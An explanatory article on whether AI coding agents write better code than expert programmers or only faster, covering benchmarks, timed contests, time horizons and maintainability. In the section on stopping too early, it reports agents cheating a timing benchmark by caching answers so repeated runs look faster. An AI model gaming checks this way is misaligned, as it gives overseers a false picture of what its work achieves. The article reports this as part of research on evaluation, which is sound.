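# Do AI coding agents write better code than expert programmers, or only write it faster?

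## What "better" and "faster" mean for code, and three kinds of time

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks with little or no human steering. Given a task in ordinary language, such as a bug report, it searches the existing program, edits files, runs commands, tests its changes and responds to errors until it has a result to deliver. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 628 studies, Kadam noted that language models now write a large share of new code. On many timed tests, agents match or beat expert programmers.

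Software often stays in use for years, during which other people read it, repair it and add to it. Whether AI coding agents write better code than experts, or only write it faster, therefore depends on more than whether a program ran correctly when it was delivered. It also depends on which kind of time is measured and who counts as an expert. A single benchmark score leaves out most of this because of how benchmarks award points.

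### How a test-scored benchmark works

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every version of every file. Anyone who wants to change the code submits a pull request, a proposed change that others review and then merge or reject. The maintainer is the person responsible for the project, who decides which changes go in. Most serious projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run one part of the software on a known input and compare the output with the right answer.

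A test-scored benchmark scores a solution only by whether it passes an automated test suite. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known example, *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

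For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase. The evaluators then apply its patch and run the tests that failed before it, along with a median of 51 others that check whether older features still work. If every test passes, the issue counts as resolved. No person reads the patch, so a passing patch that copies an existing function into a second file scores the same as one that reuses the original.

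The tasks are real but small. The projects' own fixes changed 32.8 lines on average, in codebases that average 438,000 lines. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The first agent built for such work, SWE-agent, later resolved 12.47%, according to SWE-bench's website. By September 2026 the top system scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version, and Kadam reports that the evaluation company vals.ai had archived that version as saturated.

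Even a perfect test score would not settle whether agents write better code than expert programmers. The tests have flaws, partly because, as OpenAI pointed out in July 2026, they were written to check one specific change, not to serve as a general standard. The research organisation METR (2026) also showed maintainers patches that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

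### Which parts of quality a test suite can observe

The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC, 2023) divides software product quality into nine characteristics. Kadam treats four of them as measurable in source code: correct behaviour, runtime performance, security, and readability together with maintainability.

Test suites check whether code behaves correctly, but only in the cases somebody thought to include. The standard's term for correct behaviour is functional suitability, which covers both "stated and implied needs" in the wording that arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* reproduces. Implied needs rarely have a test. Adding tests can also change the result. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, by a factor of 80, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

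Running performance means the time and memory a program uses. A test suite can measure it by timing the code and comparing it with a reference solution, but correctness benchmarks like SWE-bench do neither. On one set of exercises, correct solutions by GPT-4, now an old model, took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human reference solutions. Newer models have not obviously closed this gap. In Kadam's trials of thirteen current models, security and maintainability scores rose with general capability, but efficiency scores did not.

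Security is harder to observe, because ordinary tests check how a program handles the inputs its author had in mind, and attackers supply others. Testers can write attacks and run them like any other test. In the benchmark BaxBench, such attacks succeeded on around half of the server programs that had passed every functional test. Kadam found a similar gap with current agents, which wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in another benchmark, SusVibes. Security and functionality need to be measured together, because a program that does nothing is secure but useless.

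The remaining qualities are readability, how easily a person can follow the code, and maintainability, how easily someone can later understand and change it without breaking it. Tests run at delivery cannot measure maintainability because the later change has not happened yet, so researchers use proxies. The oldest in common use is cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function. A function that runs straight from top to bottom scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. A high score suggests that the code is hard to follow and test.

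Complexity measures give only a rough idea of how easy code is to change. A comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, which Kadam cites, found that these measures added little information once the researchers accounted for the functions' size. Language models' readability ratings also matched people's poorly in one study, with correlations of 0.25 for Java code and 0.02 for Python code, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A more direct test is to have someone change the code and see how easily they can do it.

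Correctness also can't stand in for the other qualities of code. On a set of C# tasks, correctness and structural quality were almost uncorrelated (0.075). Yet *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a synthesis of empirical studies, reports that researchers measure correctness most often and that runtime performance is among the qualities they measure least.

### Speed, throughput and three kinds of time

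"Faster" can mean taking less time to reach a given result (speed) or finishing more work in a period (throughput), such as more merged changes per developer per month. An agent that takes longer than a maintainer to fix any single bug can still have higher throughput, because its owner can run sixteen copies overnight. Throughput also depends on what happens after the code is written. Harvey's guide *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, from a long-running research programme on software teams, defines it as the number of changes that move through the whole system and reach users in a period. If reviewers are already the bottleneck, writing code faster makes the review queue longer.

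Discussions of AI and "time horizons" add another confusion, because the phrase can refer to three quantities:

- The time budget is the working time a person or an agent has before someone scores the result.
- The task length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, whatever time the agent takes.
- The code lifetime is the period after delivery in which people use, read, repair and extend the code.

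METR's much-quoted 50% time horizon measures difficulty as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon usually works for less than two hours. The time horizon also doesn't measure how well the code will hold up two years later.

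One project shows how much the three kinds of time can differ. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how he used 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, to write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

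That is a remarkable result for a two-week budget. The task was also long. Nobody timed a person doing it, but Carlini estimated that the bill was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, let alone with a team.

The code looked less promising over the long term. Near the end of the project, new features began to break old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check on every change. New features and repairs still "frequently broke existing functionality" as he tried to improve the compiler further. With all its optimisations on, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC, the standard free compiler, does with all of its optimisations off. Carlini judged the source code reasonable, but well short of what an expert in Rust, the language the agents used, would write.

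Chris Lattner, an outside reviewer who has built several widely used compilers, was kinder. In a review that Willison quotes, he called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation". This is a single project, no human team did the same job for comparison, and Opus 4.6 has since had successors. But it does show that a program can pass 99% of its tests and still be hard to change.

### Four fair comparisons

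A fair comparison between agents and experts has to hold something constant, and the choice determines what the result can show.

A contest fixes the time and compares the results. Everyone gets the same problem and the same number of hours, and the better program wins. This is a fair comparison if both sides also have the same information and tools. It measures the best result each competitor can reach before the deadline, so a competitor who writes quickly has time for more attempts, and nobody has a reason to spend time on qualities the judges do not score, usually readability.

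To compare speed, we can hold the result fixed and compare the times, but it is hard to decide when the work is finished. If passing the tests is enough, an agent may finish in minutes with a patch that a maintainer would send back. METR similarly warned against reading its maintainer study as a direct comparison of agents and humans, because the agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The total must also include the time a person spends writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand, which METR (2026) lists in a note on the limits of its time horizons.

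Researchers can measure maintainability by keeping the follow-on task and its author the same and varying who wrote the earlier code. A follow-on task is a later change to code that another person or an agent has already written. For example, the same programmer might add the same feature to two versions of a program, one written by an expert and one by an agent. If the feature takes longer or fails more often on the agent's version, the earlier code is the likely cause. If a different programmer worked on each version, differences in their skill could also affect the result. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a design of this kind, with chains of two pull requests in which the second builds on the first.

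Finally, failures should be compared per change as well as in total. The evidence for this comes from live projects after the merge, a stage that benchmarks do not cover, as *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out. That study compares agents' pull requests with human ones from the same repositories. The weak point is that maintainers may give agents the routine changes and keep the delicate ones for themselves, which would make the agents look more skilled than they are.

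An agent can have a lower rate of faulty changes than an expert and still produce more of them in total. In a hypothetical example, an expert makes 100 changes to a project and 6% are faulty, while an agent makes 200 changes in the same period and 5% are faulty. The expert has made 6 faulty changes and the agent has made 10.

| Invented figures | Changes | Share faulty | Faulty changes | Sound changes |
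|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 6% | 6 | 94 |
| Agent | 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |
| Agent, held to 100 changes | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |

The agent introduces fewer faults per change, but the project ends up with ten faults instead of six. To double the number of changes without adding faults, the agent would have to lower its fault rate to 3%. The blog post *Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse* bases its argument on this multiplication and uses a more extreme example. If an agent is half as likely as a person to make a mistake in each change but makes ten times as many changes, it introduces five times as many faults.

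The arithmetic is right, but it isn't enough to show that the result is worse. In the table the agent also delivers 96 more sound changes, and four extra faults may be acceptable if users wanted those changes. That depends on how serious the faults are and whether people can find and repair them fast enough. Agents can help with the repairs, though in the post that work counts against the productivity gain.

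Harvey reports that speed and stability go together for most teams, but a faster team may still have more failures to handle. His main measure of stability, the change fail rate, is the ratio of failures to deployments. A team that doubles its deployments while its fail rate stays the same has twice as many failures, yet it looks as stable as before.

### Who counts as an expert

The expert in these comparisons may be a job candidate solving an unfamiliar problem under a time limit, or a contest finalist who is exceptionally quick at small, self-contained problems but may never have maintained a large system. The expert may also be a skilled professional who is new to the project, or a maintainer who has worked on it for years and knows why each odd-looking line is there.

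The last two can differ greatly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers of METR's own code on the same issues. The agents of that period succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would. The people METR times to calculate its time horizons resemble the contractors. They average about five years of experience, and METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer who knows little about the project. If the same gap holds elsewhere, an agent that finishes a job in a fifth of a contractor's time is at best as fast as a maintainer.

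## Contests that give programmers and AI agents the same time

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) was one of the earliest contests to give experts and AI agents the same time to work. The agents were from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the way the result changed with the time budget still affects how people read newer contests. *RE-Bench* set seven open-ended tasks in machine learning engineering, the work of making AI models train and run well. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the researchers' strong reference solution.

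With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, partly because agents get started much faster. With eight hours, the experts narrowly led, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The 32 hours of human time in the study are a total over separate eight-hour attempts, and no engineer spent four days improving a single solution. The researchers scored by best-of-k, which means a competitor gets k attempts and only the highest score counts. The human score at 32 hours is therefore the best of four attempts, mostly by different people.

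Keeping the best of four attempts raises the score even if nobody improves after the eighth hour. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of matching the reference solution, all four would miss it with probability 0.76⁴, about 33%, so the best of the four would match it about 67% of the time. This is only an illustration, and the real tasks may not have been equally hard. Still, the experts' lead at 32 hours partly reflects how much their results varied. It doesn't show how one engineer would have done with four days on a single problem.

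### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic's Claude agents have caught up with the company's own job candidates. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the take-home test that Anthropic gives to candidates for performance engineer, a job that involves making programs run faster on given hardware.

Each candidate receives a slow program that walks through a tree-shaped data structure, and a Python simulator of an imaginary chip that resembles the ones used to train AI models. The candidate has to rewrite the program to finish in as few clock cycles as possible. The chip can carry out several instructions in each cycle and apply one instruction to many numbers at once, but only if the programmer arranges the work that way. The programmer also decides by hand what goes into the chip's small, fast memory. Hume made the problem deep enough that even strong candidates would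 not finish. More than 1,000 people have taken the test, and they were free to use AI tools.

The first version of the test had a four-hour limit. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by leaving the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the four hours. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle, built a second version that started there, and cut the limit to two hours, mainly because a shorter test was easier to schedule.

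That version worked for several months. Then a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing mark in under an hour and stopped because it wrongly concluded that memory bandwidth prevented further gains. Most people stop at the same point. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found the trick and kept improving. Within two hours, it had matched the best human score for that time limit.

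The best human had used Claude 4 heavily and steered it, and Opus 4.5 had received a hint, so this was hardly a contest between a person and a machine. Anthropic then ran Opus 4.5 on the same test in a harness, software that lets a model use far more computing on one problem, and the model beat the two-hour human score.

Anthropic has since released the test publicly, and other people have run newer models on it. Paradigm, an investment firm that hosts a leaderboard for the test, lists several runs in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*. Lower numbers in the table are better.

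| Model and set-up | Working time | Clock cycles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, harness | Many hours | 2,164 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best two-hour human) | Not stated | 1,790 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harness | 2 hours | 1,579 | Hume |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, harness | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harness | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | Hume |
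| Claude Opus 4.5, improved harness | Many hours | 1,363 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single run | 3 hours | 1,378 | Paradigm |
| Claude Fable 5, single run | 4 hours | 999 | Paradigm |

Opus 4.5 gained little from more time. It reached 1,579 cycles in 2 hours and 1,487 in 11.5 hours, about 6% fewer with nearly six times as long. The two-hour version started at 18,532 cycles, according to documentation of the public test on Mintlify, so Opus 4.5 removed almost 17,000 cycles in the first two hours and 92 in the next nine and a half.

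The program could still be made much faster. With a better harness the same model reached 1,363 cycles, and Fable 5 later reached 999 in a single four-hour run. The plateau came from the model and its harness, and both have improved. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, also got better results with more time. Its program needed 1,990 cycles after three hours and 1,404 after 48, although the longer run used a different, iterative set-up.

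When Hume was writing, the fastest human solution produced without a time limit was still well ahead of anything Claude had achieved, even with many hours of computing. Hume did not give that solution's cycle count, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 has passed it. Paradigm's figures also deserve some caution because they come from single runs on a community project with no link to Anthropic, and Paradigm warns that a repeat may give different results.

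Unfamiliar problems, as well as more time, helped people compete with the model. Hume's first attempt at a replacement test was a problem about moving data around on a chip, which Opus 4.5 solved once it had a longer thinking budget. Engineers on many platforms have struggled with that problem, so the model had plenty of examples to draw on. The second attempt used puzzles with a tiny, deliberately strange instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and Hume's colleagues could beat it on others. However, the new test looks much less like the job.

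### AtCoder's optimisation contests

AtCoder, a Japanese programming platform, runs contests in which agents and people have the same problem and deadline. Its heuristic contests set one problem that nobody can solve perfectly in the time available, and the best approximation wins. In an example from *ALE-Bench*, a benchmark based on past contests, a contestant's program receives a map with many deliveries. It must choose some of them and plan a route that visits each pickup point before the matching drop-off, with shorter routes scoring better.

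Contestants at the 2025 world final had ten hours. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee, won with about 1.81 trillion points. An OpenAI model came second with about 1.65 trillion, according to heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), which put the gap at 9.5%. The model had led for much of the day. As in RE-Bench, the agent led early and the human led late, although this time a single person worked for all ten hours.

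Heise reports that all contestants used identical hardware from AtCoder. Presumably, this covered only the machines that ran the submitted programs, not the computers that ran OpenAI's model as it wrote them.

Sakana AI, a company that builds agents for problems like these, entered its ALE-Agent in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour contest held on December 14, 2025. The agent finished first in a field of 804. It called two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a total of 4,773 times, or about 20 times a minute. Sakana AI reported that the entry cost about $1,300.

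In this investment problem, a player could buy machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on up several levels, and had to choose what to upgrade and when. Like most strong contestants, the agent first built a reasonable plan and then refined it by simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes, keeps those that improve the plan, and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. The agent also tried rebuilding large parts of the plan at once, which mattered a great deal.

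Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and ranks 24th in the world in these contests, had expected language models to do badly on it. He was stunned by the result and impressed by the unexpected annealing method. He thought people had still done better at constructing the initial plan, and he attributed the win to an overwhelming number of trials combined with the models' reasoning. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests, likewise observed that the agent had tended to do best in short ones.

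ALE-Agent won a contest in December, but Sakana AI calculated that the agent's rating over all its contests would place it 66th among active users. That is very good, but well below the top.

### The 2026 finals

OpenAI's system won the 2026 heuristic final, even though the organisers had picked a problem meant to suit humans. The final lasted two days, and the longer time limit should also have helped the humans if the pattern in RE-Bench had held. Dębiak wrote afterwards that the system "completely demolished human competitors", as quoted in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

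The margin is hard to express in points. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the winning score, though he stressed that the number was hard to predict. He seems to think that a finalist could have reached the same score, but much later. If he is right, the system's program was better at the deadline largely because the system had worked faster.

The contest's rules gave some protection against lucky or overfitted programs. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. AtCoder set the final ranking by running each contestant's last working submission on inputs not used for the provisional standings during the contest.

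The rules also closed submissions from 22:00 on the first day to 08:00 on the second, but work did not necessarily stop. If OpenAI's system kept running, it had ten more hours to work, while the finalists needed at least some of that time for sleep. A contest that runs past a day can therefore give an AI system more working time than people, even when both have the same deadline.

In the algorithm final that followed, contestants had to find an exact method for each of five mathematical problems rather than improve an approximation, and each program either passed or failed. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's system solved all five in the seven-hour contest, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The year before, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to take part in this division.

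AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth a total of 8,300 points: 900 for each of the first two, 1,500 for the third and 2,500 for each of the last two. The system therefore took every point available. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the runner-up finished with 4,300. No human solved the third or fifth problem, so the runner-up's points must have come from the other three.

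Speed alone explains less of the result in this contest. After two hours, the system had failed several times on the two hardest problems, and it needed about three hours to solve the first of them. In earlier contests it had usually solved everything within an hour. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that these problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before, and that six months earlier they could not have solved most of the set. It is not known whether the human finalists would have solved the problems with another day.

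Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with no internet access and a small harness that let it use more computing power during the contest. The Decoder does not report how much it used, but the system's resources were far from equal to those of the human finalists, even though both had the same time. OpenAI sponsored the event, but this is no reason to doubt the points, because AtCoder set the problems and did the scoring.

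### Training code, with days to work on it

Performance engineers at AI companies often work on the code that trains the models, where a small gain can save a lot of computing. Anthropic tests its models on a task of this kind. It reports that Claude made the training code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

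In under a year, the models went from slightly below what a person achieves in a day to far above it. How far above is unclear, because the human estimate stops at a fourfold gain. Later gains usually take more hours than early ones, so multiplying that estimate would not show how long a person would need to reach a 52-fold gain.

People are still ahead in a public contest that allows much more time. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a challenge to improve the optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts a model's internal numbers. The starting code scores 3,290 and the human record is 2,600, with lower scores being better. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 3,010 after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days.

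Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap between the starting code and the human record on the first day, and another 41% over the following week or so. The agents of 2024 gained less than people from extra time, but Fable 5 was still making progress after a week. Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap in 2.9 days. The human record is the best result anyone has achieved, not a timed attempt, so we can't tell from it what one expert would do in 8.7 days.

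On tasks scored by a number, the lead that people held over AI agents at longer time limits has therefore shrunk, and it disappeared in AtCoder's two-day final. The remaining lead is clearest when agents are compared with people who had no deadline.

### Matching an expert's finished work

Two benchmarks compare an agent's work with an optimisation that a human expert has already made to a real project. *GSO* (2025) takes its 102 tasks from expert developers' commits (saved changes to a repository). The agent receives the code from before the expert's change and a script that runs slowly, and has to make the code faster without changing what it does. Epoch AI's *GSO*, an outside description of the benchmark, reproduces the instructions, which also ask for general improvements, not just ones that suit the script.

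According to the GSO leaderboard, an attempt at one of the benchmark's tasks succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks of the same type. Both benchmarks compare an agent's patch with the expert's finished work, however long that took, so neither is an equal-time contest.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiles the public scores up to April 30, 2026. On GSO, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 41.18%, or 42 of the 102 tasks, and GPT-5.2 followed with 27.45%. On SWE-fficiency, where a score of 1 means equal to the expert, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 0.225, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.155.

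Opus 4.6 matched the expert on the median SWE-fficiency task (1.006) and beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks. Its overall score was only 0.155 because of the way SWE-fficiency calculates its average.

For each task, the benchmark divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio, so small ratios affect it most. A failed patch counts as no speed-up. If the expert made the code 1,000 times as fast, a failure on that task has a ratio of 0.001 and adds 1,000 to the sum, while matching the expert would add 1. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and failed on that one would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

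In the official scores, the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, depending on the agent. When Chen and colleagues limited how much any one task could lower the score, Opus 4.6's score rose to 0.952. They accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalize severe failures, and someone who runs a large service might want it to. But the low official scores do not mean that agents usually fall far short of experts. A newer model may also do better on the official scale. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* lists a score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3 as of June 2026, though the developer reported that figure itself and nobody has verified it.

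Agents succeed less often on GSO partly because it is harder. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GSO measures speed on hidden tests with different inputs, while SWE-fficiency measures it only on the script that the agent has seen. In 59% of GSO tasks, the expert also changed code in a lower-level language such as C, which agents handle less well than Python.

The expert's result can also be an unreliable target. When Chen and colleagues reran the experts' own patches on four types of cloud machine, only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks met the benchmark's original standard every time, compared with 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498. At least one of ten public entries matched or beat the expert on 384 of these 450 reliable tasks. This is again a best-of-k result, which takes the best entry for each task after the scores are known, and no single agent came close to it.

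### Stopping too early, and cheating the clock

Agents often fall short of the expert because they stop too soon, typically after finding a change that passes the tests and speeds up the script a little. To keep agents working, Deng and colleagues built a workflow called PerfAgent. After every submission, it runs the relevant tests, measures where the program still spends its time, and sends the agent back to work with that information, up to five times.

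PerfAgent raised the share of GPT-5.1's patches that matched the expert from 19.6% to 39.2% on GSO, and from 26% to 74% on a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency. GPT-5.1 was no longer a leading model by the time the study appeared. When the ordinary agent made five separate attempts at each GSO task and the best was chosen using the hidden results, the share reached only 26.5%. This cost $11.01 per task, compared with $2.88 for PerfAgent.

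These results suggest that agents can benefit from extra time. On GSO, the average speed-up of the submitted patches rose from 2.5 times in the first round to 6.4 times in the fifth. The agent could use a longer time budget when something outside it kept measuring the result and making it continue.

Under pressure to improve a number, agents also cheated. SWE-fficiency times a script by running the same work many times. An agent can store the answer on the first run and return it on later runs, which greatly reduces the average time without making the program do the work any faster. In an early version of the experiment, an agent that received only timing feedback seemed to match the expert on 62% of tasks. The figure fell to 44% after Deng and colleagues removed the patches that cheated. When they timed only the first run, the number of cheating patches fell from 18 to 3.

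Contest organisers can close a loophole like that once they know about it. But none of the contests and benchmarks above scores maintainability. AtCoder and the hiring test score a program only by running it. GSO and SWE-fficiency use code from maintained projects but check only whether a patch is correct and fast.

One GSO task asks for a faster version of a text-replacement function in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. PerfAgent's first two patches used fairly simple shortcuts and made the function 1.4 and then 2.36 times as fast. The third added a purpose-built routine in C and reached 5.56 times. That routine gives NumPy's maintainers more code to understand and keep working, which the benchmark doesn't take into account. The extra code may well have been worth it, since the human expert had taken the same approach, but the expert was judging that for a real project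 and the agent was only trying to make the function faster.

Hume reports that performance engineers at Anthropic still have plenty to do, even though agents now match the best candidates on the old test. Part of their job is to make Claude's code simpler and more elegant. Hume wanted to test applicants on this, but found it hard to do objectively without a lot of time or shared knowledge of the project.

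## Why short tests favour AI agents

In RE-Bench, the 2024 contest, agents led the experts after two hours but trailed them after eight. One reason is that people start slowly. Hume reports that people typically spend half of Anthropic's two-hour hiring test understanding the problem before they start to improve the program. Hume also doubted that steering Claude would help a candidate much, because the candidate would always be catching up with what Claude had just done.

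Agents avoid most of this delay. METR attributes their speed largely to their taking fewer actions. They often write working code on the first attempt, while a person writes, runs and rewrites it, and they have less to look up. Many also produce code much faster than a programmer can type.

A head start like this matters less as the test gets longer. An hour of reading uses up half of a two-hour test but only 3% of a 32-hour one.

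### Known techniques and repeated attempts

Agents have less to look up because they know the common techniques of many fields. Claude Opus 4.5 solved Hume's problem about moving data around on a chip by drawing on what Hume calls a "larger toolbox of experience".

Agents make most of their gains early. In a note on AI research costs, METR (2026) asks why an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget can't be run twice for twice the gain. It suggests that the agent may be able to find only some types of improvement. It finds those quickly, and more time or money then adds very little.

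This explanation fits METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest among volunteers to train a small language model in the least time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the speedrun's maintainer admired one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 but thought most of the agents' other ideas were just parameter tweaking. The limit can change with newer models, though. Claude Fable 5 was still improving after a week in Prime Intellect's version of the contest.

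A fast competitor can also make more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. Suppose an agent needs 12 minutes per attempt and succeeds 15% of the time, while a person needs the full two hours and succeeds 50% of the time. The agent can make ten attempts, and 1 − 0.85^10 is about 80%. It wins more often than the person even though each of its attempts is much less likely to work.

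The agent needs a reliable way to recognise the best attempt, because if it picked one of the ten at random, its chance of success would fall back to 15%. A test suite or a contest score can sort ten programs in minutes, but no equally quick check can show whether a program will be easy to change next year.

Even a numerical score can be misleading. In METR's speedrun trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress because the chart showed the best score so far. When METR measured their final programs again, the programs were no faster than the starting version. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that measures many versions will eventually get a lucky result.

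Attempts by the same model are not independent. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If attempts were independent, a 50% success rate per attempt would give a 98% chance of at least one success in six attempts. But an agent that always fails on a third of the tasks cannot solve more than about 67% of them, however often it tries.

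### When a person overtakes an agent

A simple model shows how these advantages can put an agent ahead early and a person ahead later. The figures in it are invented. Each competitor's score after t hours is

score = C(1 − e^(−(t − s)/τ))

Here C is the highest score the competitor can reach, s is the time spent reading before the score starts to rise from zero, and τ (tau) is the number of hours of work it then takes to reach 63% of C. The person has C = 100, s = 1 hour and τ = 8 hours. The agent has C = 60, s = 0 and τ = 1 hour.

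| Invented scores | After 2 hours | After 8 hours | After 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person new to the problem | 12 | 58 | 98 |
| Agent with a ceiling of 60 | 52 | 60 | 60 |
| Agent with a ceiling of 95 | 82 | 95 | 95 |
| Maintainer, five times as fast as the newcomer | 68 | 99 | 100 |

After two hours the agent leads by 52 to 12. The hour the person spends reading first explains only part of the gap, since a person who started at once would still score 22. The person would catch up after about 8.3 hours and eventually write a much better program.

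If the agent's ceiling rises to 95, the curves cross near 25 hours, and if it rises above 100, they never cross. The person performs equally well in all three cases, so the crossing point depends on the agent and the task. "People win after eight hours" was a fair description for the agents in RE-Bench, but in AtCoder's 2026 heuristic final the human finalists did not catch up in two days.

Crossing points calculated from real data are just as unstable. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to the human rate. The figure in the title depends on how well METR's human testers did. If properly motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

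### Testers who are new to the code

METR's testers know much less about the code than its maintainers would, so METR thinks an expert doing similar work in a familiar project would probably need less time than the testers took. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

In the last row of the table, the person is five times as fast at both reading and working, which is the low end of that range. The test and the agent are the same as before, but this maintainer overtakes the weaker agent after about 55 minutes and scores 68 after two hours.

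METR's choice of testers is still fair in one sense, because the agent is new to the code too. The result is misleading only if someone reads it as a comparison with the project's own experts. The choice of testers also doesn't explain what happened at AtCoder, where the problems were new to everyone and the finalists were among the best in the world.

### What training rewards and scores leave out

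Agents also do well on tests because developers train them on similar tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. This works best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says the method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

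METR's latest results fit this account. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks relevant to AI research, including some that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

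Kwa and colleagues had earlier rated METR's tasks for "messiness", giving points for features such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they were improving at a similar rate on both.

Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users, even though programmers can test such code. The two kinds of task may also have differed in length.

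Short tests also leave out problems that appear after the deadline. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, and very few tasks penalize mistakes. METR asks its human testers to finish as quickly as possible, so they too have little reason to explain their code clearly for the next programmer.

Ignoring later problems favours agents only if their code causes more of them than a person's would. In the speedrun, the maintainer judged about 70% of the best models' contributions fit to merge, so a score based on training time alone would also have counted work the project would not have kept. In METR's study of SWE-bench, maintainers also rejected some patches that had passed the tests. Neither result shows how much work the code would have taken to maintain.

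### How METR builds the 50% time horizon

METR calculates the 50% time horizon from tasks of very different lengths. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

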